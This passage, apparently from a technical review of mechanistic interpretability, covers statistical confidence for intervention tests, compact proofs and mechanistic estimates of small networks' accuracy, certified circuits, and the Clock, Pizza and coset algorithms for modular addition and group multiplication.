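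A related problem is how much a score from a limited number of interventions can support. Suppose 940 of 1,000 randomly drawn swaps give the predicted answer. If the researchers fixed the number of swaps in advance, Asiaee's simplest method gives a margin of

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of swaps and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.043, so the researchers can claim a true success rate of at least 89.7%.

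This calculation is not valid if they check the results after every swap and stop once the score looks good, because repeated checking gives them many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Asiaee's solution is to divide the 5% risk among all the possible stopping points. The risk allowed at the nth swap is

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and these values add up to δ over all n. After 1,000 swaps, the margin is 0.095, so the researchers can claim only 84.5%, but they may check as often as they like. A more elaborate version, which takes into account how much the individual results vary, reduced the number of interventions needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

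Asiaee also lets researchers test suspected failures more often without distorting the score. Suppose 1% of the swaps in the stated scope are of a rare type that always fails, and all others succeed, so the true failure rate is 1%. A researcher who draws half of the tests from the full mixture and half from the rare type will see failures in 50.5% of tests. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by how common that swap is in the stated scope, divided by how often the researcher drew it. The rare swaps get a weight of about 0.02 and the others a weight of 2, which brings the expected failure rate back to 1%.

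The guarantee applies only to the stated mixture of inputs and interventions. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 supports a different claim from swapping each with probability 0.5, and neither test covers a new prompt form. Researchers who try many explanations on the same swaps and report the best one also need to correct for the number they tried.

### Stating the assumptions

Statistics can show how often an explanation predicts correctly, but not whether it is the only explanation that would. Concluding that it is the only one requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions and want papers to state them. The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers are expected to explain why their data show a cause and not just a correlation.

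Their proposal has five requirements. A paper should:

- say in its abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association;
- name the strategy that supports the causal claim;
- list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
- for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it;
- discuss how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

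Lin and Liu list three assumptions for the IOI circuit: the circuit includes every route by which the model identifies the indirect object, patching does not activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' completeness test casts doubt on the first assumption. If their paper had listed completeness as an assumption, readers could have seen which conclusions depended on it.

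The evidence that papers neglect this is mixed. None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's main audit had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Two coders also found no such section in a larger audit of 30 papers, which Lin and Liu treat as a robust result. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would rarely reveal whether a paper had such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

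Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that interpretability is engineering, and reply that papers that avoid causal language would be exempt from their requirements. They answer the objection that the field is too young for formal rules by saying that they ask only for assumptions the experiments already require. The most serious difficulty is probably that authors would copy the same list of assumptions into every paper, and Lin and Liu want reviewers to reject lists without real tests. Any paper could include the assumption "Patching does not activate parallel circuits", but it helps a reader only if the authors also name an intervention that could show it to be false.

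## Proofs and error estimates as a stricter standard

An explanation may fail on the next swap even if it has predicted every earlier one correctly. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by reasoning from the model's weights, which determine its output on every input. A good explanation should make that reasoning easier. For instance, if we know that a model finds the largest number in a list by attending to it and copying it, we can check those two steps instead of running the model on every possible list.

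### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations of how a model works to prove statements such as "this model is right on at least 95% of inputs". Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design, followed by that calculation for one particular model. The calculation is by far the longer part, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

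A proof of a model's accuracy can be judged by its length and by the tightness of its bound, which is the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Both measures are needed, because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the model, and proving that the accuracy is at least 0% is trivial. An explanation of how the model works is valuable if it makes the proof much shorter without loosening the bound much.

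Most explanations leave out part of the model, so a proof must hold even if the unexplained parts take the values that reduce accuracy the most. Gross and colleagues call assigning these worst-case values pessimal ablation. Errors that happen to cancel can raise a causal scrubbing score, but they cannot raise a proven lower bound above the model's true accuracy.

### The Max-of-K transformer

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences, although they had seen fewer than 2.5% of them in training.

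The head attends more to larger numbers. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence 12, 40, 37, 5, the 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37, or 98% of the total. The head then copies what it attends to by raising that number's logit. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which are rarely the largest of four. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

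The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average, which is most extreme when a single item gets all the weight. For the sequence 12, 40, 37, 5, it is enough to check simpler sequences that replace the 12 and the 37 with copies of one number, such as 12, 40, 12, 5 and 37, 40, 37, 5. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

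Even shorter proofs make the same worst-case assumption about all numbers well below the largest one. This works because those numbers get little attention. These proofs must count a sequence as a failure if its two largest numbers are too close together, which is the case for about 7% of sequences in the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely.

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
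|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The mean+diff trick tightens error bounds that are too loose because they take the worst case for each part of a model separately, which is a common problem. Suppose two parts add 10 and −8 to the right answer's lead on one kind of input, and −6 and 9 on another. The lead is 2 or 3, so the model is always right. But adding the separate worst cases gives −6 − 8 = −14, which doesn't prove that the model is right. The trick is to add the second part's average for each kind of input to the first part before taking the worst case, which gives 2. If the second part also varies by up to 0.5 around that average, we subtract 0.5, so the proven lead is 1.5.

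Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally relied on more of the explanation. The researchers measured this by counting the values that a proof still has to check without an explanation. Brute force leaves about a billion such values, the cubic proof 16,000 and the sub-cubic proofs 4,000 to 8,000.

The bound also reflects how well the explanation fits a particular model. Some sub-cubic proofs approximate the attention scores with a single pattern in which larger numbers score higher. Models that followed this pattern more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. The relationship was moderate, with an R² of 0.41 for the proof strategy where it was strongest.

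The saving in computation is much larger for longer sequences. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. All these proofs, however, treat the model's arithmetic as exact. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding errors to future work.

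### Small errors that add up

The proofs get much weaker when they combine several small errors. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated the main patterns in these matrices from the remainder, which looked like random noise. They then needed to know how much the remainder could change the difference between two attention scores.

Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. In the most closely studied model, the leftover part changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, which is too little to matter much. But finding that value requires multiplying the leftover matrices together, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. The table shows the results of methods that need less computation.

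| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the answer | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, then combine | 43 |
| Use the overall size of each matrix's entries, then combine | 2,732 |

A change of 43 is as large as the effect of increasing a number by about 6. A change of 2,732 is larger than the difference between the scores for the numbers 0 and 63, so the proof could not rule out that the model attends to the smallest number.

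The bounds grow because they assume that each matrix stretches the vectors that the previous one has already stretched most. This doesn't happen in the real model, but Gross and colleagues had no proof of that shorter than multiplying the matrices. They suspect that often no short, readable reason exists. This is a serious obstacle for larger models, which have many more places where such errors can combine.

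### Estimates instead of proofs

One way around the problem is to base the estimate on typical behaviour rather than the worst case. If 100 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their sum could be as large as 100, but its size is typically about 10. Such an estimate isn't guaranteed, but it can be far more accurate. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried to estimate the average probability that a model gives to the largest of several different numbers.

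The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also funded the work on compact proofs, has made estimates of this kind its standard for explanations. To ARC, explaining why a model performs well means deducing an estimate of its accuracy from its structure, without generalising from sample runs, which it calls a mechanistic estimate. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights) for testing the approach.

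A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For a model that chooses between ten positions, we could guess an accuracy of 10% before looking at any weights. ARC therefore compares estimates with random sampling at equal computing cost. If a model's true accuracy is 95.3%, testing it on 1,000 random inputs gives a typical error of

√( 0.953 · 0.047 / 1000 ) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that costs as much as those 1,000 runs should be at least as accurate. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many models, which it makes by retraining or by adding noise to the weights. It conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match sampling, given suitable advice about the model.

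ARC's second test, surprise accounting, is harder to pass. It measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking a fact that had an even chance of being true adds 1 bit to the total, and checking one that had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048). Any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy after these checks is also added. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select it. An explanation that lists hundreds of coincidences in the weights would fail this test even if it predicted the accuracy exactly.

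### A model with ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied most receive a list of numbers and have to output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and update the same few neurons at each step. The smallest of the three that ARC describes in detail has two neurons, p and q, and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to output the position of the smaller one.

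ARC also built a version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After the first number, its neurons are

p = max(0, x₀)  and  q = max(0, −x₀)

After the second, they become

p′ = max(0, x₁ − p + q)  and  q′ = max(0, p − q − x₁)

The logit for the first position is p′ − q′, and the logit for the second is q′ − p′.

| | Inputs 3, 5 | Inputs 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 3 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
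| p′ and q′ | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Logits | 2 and −2 | −2 and 2 |
| Answer | First position | Second position |

Both answers point to the 3. We can also show that the network is right for every pair of different numbers. p − q equals x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative, so the two logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. The larger logit is always the one for the position of the smaller number.

The trained model is not quite as tidy. Its weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones once its neurons are rescaled, but they differ in size. The second logit minus the first is

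a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, a₀ and a₁ differ in the direction that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the model is reliable only if they are almost equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

ARC draws both inputs from the standard normal distribution, so every direction in the plane of x₀ and x₁ is equally likely. The error rate is then the share of the full circle that lies between the line where the model changes its answer and the line x₀ = x₁:

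1 / (2π · 2048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four accounts for 14 bits, checking a₀ against a₁ in the four safe regions accounts for 4, and checking that they nearly agree in the other two accounts for 22. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training, which probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It didn't measure that amount directly, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement, although the error estimate doesn't.

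### Thirty-two parameters, and 432

Checking regions one by one becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC's next model has four neurons, three inputs and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They believe they more or less fully understand this model, but they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one. They also used their analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

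The third model has 16 neurons, ten inputs and 432 parameters, with an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC understands parts of it. Some neurons compute the largest number so far, leaving out one input. If the first three inputs are 4, 9 and 7, one neuron holds roughly the largest minus the latest, 9 − 7 = 2. Another leaves out the 9 and holds 7 − 7 = 0. The difference between the two neurons shows that 9 was the largest, and leaving it out reveals the second-largest value.

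ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. But this network doesn't explain the trained one, because most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. The researchers identified simple roles for only five of the trained network's 16 neurons, and most of the others have denser connections. They also ignored approximation errors that grow as the neurons become more complicated. As a result, they couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling, and they posed this as an open challenge.

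Readers of the post made some progress. Martin Keane found that the model becomes 100% accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero, which makes its behaviour easier to study. He also pointed out that the network's calculation is linear once we know which neurons are active at each step, so the steps can be combined and analyzed with standard methods. Another reader found that a few neurons closely track the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. These descriptions are useful, but they rely partly on patterns observed in sample runs. Meeting the challenge would require deducing those patterns from the weights and calculating how often the model fails.

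The challenge still appears to be open. ARC's main advance since then concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues show how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any inputs. They describe the distribution of activations at each layer and calculate how the next layer changes it. For instance, if a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, replacing negative values with zero gives an average of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. For better accuracy, the method also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their values depart from a normal distribution.

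In random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well at estimating the probability of rare outputs, which sampling may never produce. However, training gives weights a structure that random networks lack, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on the 432-parameter model. Random networks also have no learned algorithm to recover, so an accurate estimate need not involve a readable explanation. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

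### Circuits with formal guarantees

Other work applies proof to the circuit itself. A circuit may match the full model on every tested input and still differ from it on untested ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits whose output provably stays within a set distance of the full model's output on every image in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one.

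Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. To test each removal, they join a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same image. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, then checks how far apart the two outputs could be. The component stays out only if the verifier certifies that the difference remains small enough throughout the region.

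Hadad and colleagues compared these circuits with those the same search found when it used ordinary sample tests. They used small image classifiers, in which a component was a neuron or a convolutional filter (a pattern detector that the network applies across the image).

| Images | Sample-tested circuits that meet the guarantee | Average size, sample-tested and certified | Average time for a certified circuit |
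|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits meet the guarantee by construction, so it is more informative that they needed only a few extra components. A single bad point anywhere in the region is enough for a circuit to fail, so the low figures for the other circuits don't show that they usually disagree with the model on nearby images.

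Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against a range of ablations. They let the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that they could take on images in the region, rather than setting them to zero or to an average. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits they found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. A certified circuit's guarantee therefore covers infinitely many interventions, though all of them ablate components outside the circuit.

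A guarantee of this kind can also let researchers prove that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose three components carry the values x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing one copy breaks the circuit but removing both doesn't, so a search that removes one component at a time would stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, and that their guarantees have this property when the range of ablations is broad enough.

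The method's main limit is scale. On these small networks, sample-based searches took less than a second on average, while certified searches averaged between 3 minutes and an hour and a half. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, but they hope verification will improve. The guarantees are also local, covering only images close to the chosen ones.

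### What proofs and interventions each test

A proof covers every input in its scope, but it may not show which algorithm the model uses. The cubic proof for the Max-of-K models guarantees their accuracy on all 17 million sequences, but the theorem is not about attention or copying. The explanation of how the models work only helped the researchers find a short proof. Someone might find an equally short one by exploiting regularities in the weights that nobody can interpret.

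An intervention can directly test the steps named in the explanation. For example, we can run the model on the sequence 12, 40, 37, 5 but give the head the attention weights it has on 50, 40, 37, 5. If the explanation is right, nearly all of the head's attention will go to the first position, and it will copy the 12 there, so the model will wrongly answer 12. A proof that the model is usually right doesn't imply this error. But a successful swap on this sequence doesn't guarantee that the swap will work on the next one.

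In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and find compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. The comparison is motivated partly by incompatible published explanations of the same network, trained on group multiplication. A proof score could help researchers compare such explanations, since the one that gives a tighter bound for the same amount of work has captured more of what makes the model accurate. But the score would be indirect evidence about the steps the model carries out, and researchers would still want to test an intervention for which the explanations imply different results.

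For a small enough network, the weights can settle both questions. Suppose we claim that p − q holds the first number in the hand-built model with two neurons. If the inputs are 3 and 5, and we overwrite p and q with the values they take when the first number is 7, the claim predicts that the model will treat the inputs as 7 and 5 and choose the second position. It does, because p′ becomes max(0, 5 − 7) = 0 and q′ becomes max(0, 7 − 5) = 2, which makes the second logit larger. The same formulas give the result of this swap for every possible pair of numbers, whereas the working standard requires only correct predictions on held-out interventions. Nobody has managed the equivalent for the 432-parameter model, let alone for a language model, where researchers can still run swaps but have to rely on a sample of them.

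## Modular addition and group multiplication

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. Researchers often test reverse engineering on it because a small network can learn it perfectly and they can run that network on every possible input. They have found more than one algorithm for it in trained networks, and they have disagreed about networks trained on group multiplication, a more general task.

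Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113. The prompt has the form "a b =", and the model gives its answer at the "=" token. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but took roughly 10,000 passes through the data to generalise to the rest. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

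### Numbers as angles

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found places each number on a circle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/P. The number a then sits at the angle wa and has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

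The network compares this point with the position of every possible answer c. The logit for c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, so that each step around the circle is 72°. The number 3 sits at 216° and has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 sits at 288° and has the coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The identities give

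(−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) ≈ −0.81

(−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) ≈ 0.59

This point is at 144°, which is the position of 2.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

One frequency, k, is enough to tell five numbers apart, but 113 numbers are much harder to tell apart. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 instead of 1, because eight steps almost complete a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network therefore adds the cosines for several frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five "key frequencies", k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

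The identities require products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). An attention head can compute them because it multiplies what it copies by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the attention weights vary as waves in a and b, and each head multiplies them by the waves it copies from the two numbers. The other two heads seem only to strengthen those waves. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at one frequency.

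### Fits and predictions

The evidence for this algorithm comes from patterns in the weights, fitted formulas and interventions. The intact network's loss is about 2.4·10⁻⁷, so it assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct answer for every input.

| Evidence | Result | Fit or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding weights, analyzed as waves | Concentrated in 6 of 56 frequencies, 5 of which matter later | Observed pattern |
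| Weights from the MLP to the logits | Ten waves (a sine and a cosine per key frequency) leave under 0.55% over | Fit |
| Logits | The cosine formula explains 95% of the variance | Fit of five coefficients |
| MLP activations in the ten directions those weights read | Waves in a + b explain 93% to 98% of the variance | Prediction, apart from scale |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | Loss rises by 3% | Intervention that tests a fit |
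| Remove any one key frequency from the logits | Loss rises substantially | Prediction |
| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | Loss falls by 70% | Prediction |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP's activations | Loss falls by 50% | Prediction |
| Remove those ten directions | Loss rises to 5.27, worse than guessing | Prediction |

The fits are strong partly because they need few adjustable numbers, since five coefficients account for most of the variation in 1.4 million logits (one for each combination of a, b and c). The result for the MLP's activations is more informative about the algorithm's steps, because the ten directions come from the weights and the algorithm implies what the activations along them should be. A drop in loss after an ablation suggests that the removed part was noise.

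Removing frequencies from the logits changes the output only after the network has finished computing it, so this test shows which waves the output contains but not how the network produced them. The experiments on the MLP's activations change an intermediate value, but they only remove information or clean it up. Swapping in a value from a different sum would test the algorithm more directly. In the modulo 5 example, we could replace the point at 144° with the point for 1 + 3, at 288°, and predict that the answer will change from 2 to 4.

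Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four networks trained from other seeds. Each used three or four key frequencies. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it. The key frequencies differed from seed to seed, so the claim about the kind of algorithm transfers between networks, but the details do not.

The algorithm also helps to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network's loss on its training pairs rose when they removed the key frequencies. This rise started to grow after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before the network could answer new pairs. So the network seems to have built the algorithm gradually while it still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, when a training penalty on large weights had largely eliminated those answers.

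Later work has found similar waves in other networks. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained transformers in which two separate sets of tokens stand for the same numbers, like words in two languages. Some of the transformers also learned to subtract or to pick the larger number. In all 100 networks they analyzed, ablating the selected frequencies lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a network that draws the answer as an image of a letter. Its activations contain the products of waves that the identities require, though the evidence for this is again a close fit.

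### The Clock and the Pizza

Ablating frequencies shows that a network depends on the circles, but it doesn't show that the network adds angles by multiplying coordinates. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) named this method the Clock and found a second algorithm, the Pizza, that uses the same circles differently. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention weights, so its heads could not multiply. Both learned to add modulo 59.

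The Pizza starts by averaging the positions of the two numbers, which gives the midpoint between them:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.77), which lies at 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the midpoint lies at 72°, in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the area around each line forms two opposite slices of the pizza. Doubling the angle gives both sides the same angle, because 2 · 72° = 144° and 2 · 252° = 504°, which is equivalent to 144°.

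A network can double an angle with absolute values instead of multiplication, for instance because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit for c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so pairs with the same answer get different logits. The second factor is the Clock's logit.

| Sum modulo 5 | Clock's logit for 2 | Pizza's logit for 2 |
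|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

The right answer still has the highest logit in every row, so accuracy can't distinguish the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them with two other measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in each number's embedding. A network that adds the embeddings before doing anything else must respond to both changes in the same way. A network that multiplies them usually doesn't, just as the effect of changing x in the product xy is proportional to y, while the effect of changing y is proportional to x. The similarity between the two gradients was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

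Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's logit among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is zero for a network that implements the Pizza algorithm perfectly, because the difference alone determines the logit. It was 0.17 in the network with constant attention and 0.85 in the other network.

Zhong and colleagues also intervened by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. The Pizza should then fail for numbers on nearly opposite sides of that circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. The network with constant attention dropped to zero accuracy at particular differences between the numbers, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. This is good evidence for the Pizza because it predicted that specific failure. The Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the reduced network's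 logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention weights at many points between constant and ordinary. More variable attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed more variation to learn it. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, and one wide network with ordinary attention learned the Pizza. Many learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. A claim that transformers add numbers with the Clock must therefore specify the design and training settings, and it still needs checking in each network.

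### The MLP as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out for transformers with constant attention, where the MLP has to double the midpoint's angle.

Each neuron has a preferred angle φ. If the midpoint lies at angle t, the neuron's activation is proportional to max(0, cos(t − φ)), and it pushes the output in direction 2φ. Suppose there are eight neurons, with preferred angles 45° apart. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, t is 252° and four of the neurons are active.

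| Preferred angle | Activation | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.31 | 0° |
| 225° | 0.89 | 90° |
| 270° | 0.95 | 180° |
| 315° | 0.45 | 270° |

Opposite pushes partly cancel, leaving 0.64 towards 180° and 0.44 towards 90°. Together they point to 146°, very close to the correct 144°.

With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over all preferred angles:

∫ max(0, cos(t − φ)) · cos(2φ − wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc)

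Since 2t equals w(a + b), the right-hand side is two thirds of the Clock's logit for c. An integral is the area under a curve, which we can approximate by adding the areas of thin rectangles. In this account, each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the neuron's weights determine the rectangle's width.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the direction of each neuron's push was almost exactly twice its preferred angle, and the preferred angles were spread fairly evenly. They ran the network on every input and found that the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. From the weights alone, they could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70% on this error. These bounds are loose but still informative, and they take far less computation because they don't require running the network on every input.

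The account doesn't describe every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron read and wrote the same main frequency. They calculated the errors for each frequency in these networks, and in 82% of cases all the errors were below 10%. The other 51 networks were mostly close to the pattern, but Yip and colleagues did not calculate error bounds for them.

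Their analysis also resolved a puzzle. The logits of the main network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 and 0.86), although its attention is constant. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

which helps most when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza is weakest. Suppose the extra term has a weight of 0.4. The right answer's logit is then 0.6 for two equal numbers, 0.71 for numbers a quarter of a circle apart and 0.4 for opposite numbers. The Pizza alone would give 1, 0.71 and 0. So the correction makes a Pizza's output look more like a Clock's, and anyone who compared only the logits with the two formulas would probably have chosen the wrong algorithm. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the neurons' response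 that doubles the angle, the Pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85.

### One scheme for every solution

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for an algorithm common to these solutions in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. According to Nguyen's summary in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the paper unifies all known algorithms for modular addition under an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Earlier results gave little reason to expect a shared algorithm, because one-layer transformers used only a few frequencies, simple MLP networks used all of them, and changing the training settings produced different circuits.

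Under the ordinary Chinese remainder theorem, for example, a number below 35 is determined by its remainders after division by 5 and 7. Only 23 leaves the remainders 3 and 2. To add two numbers, we can add their remainders separately and look up which number matches both results. The frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network play a roughly similar role. At frequency k = 14, the right answer is hard to distinguish from answers 8 or 16 steps away, but another frequency rules out many of these, and the frequencies together leave only one answer.

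This description fits the Clock and the Pizza equally well because both add up evidence from several frequencies. They differ in how they calculate each frequency's contribution. The claim of a universal algorithm is therefore compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding of two algorithms, as long as each claim specifies its level of detail. One could use the shared scheme to predict the effect of removing a frequency, but not whether the gradients for the two inputs will match.

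### Two explanations of group multiplication

A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing one operation in the set, and every operation has an inverse. One example is rotating a dial by whole numbers of steps, which corresponds to modular addition. Another is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network trained on S₅ receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output their product xy, the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Two research teams studied networks with the same simple design, with one hidden layer and no attention, and claimed that the networks had learned different algorithms.

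Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each operation so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For a dial, these are 2 × 2 rotation matrices, and multiplying them is the same as applying the angle-addition identities. In this account, the network converts x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer z the logit

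tr( ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z⁻¹) )

where tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when z = xy, because the product is then the identity matrix. For a dial it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit.

Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network instead uses cosets. In S₅, a typical coset they describe contains all the rearrangements that move a particular object to a particular place, such as the second object to fourth place. A neuron's two inputs cancel when xy belongs to its coset. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and favour answers outside the coset. Many neurons with different cosets together narrow down the answer.

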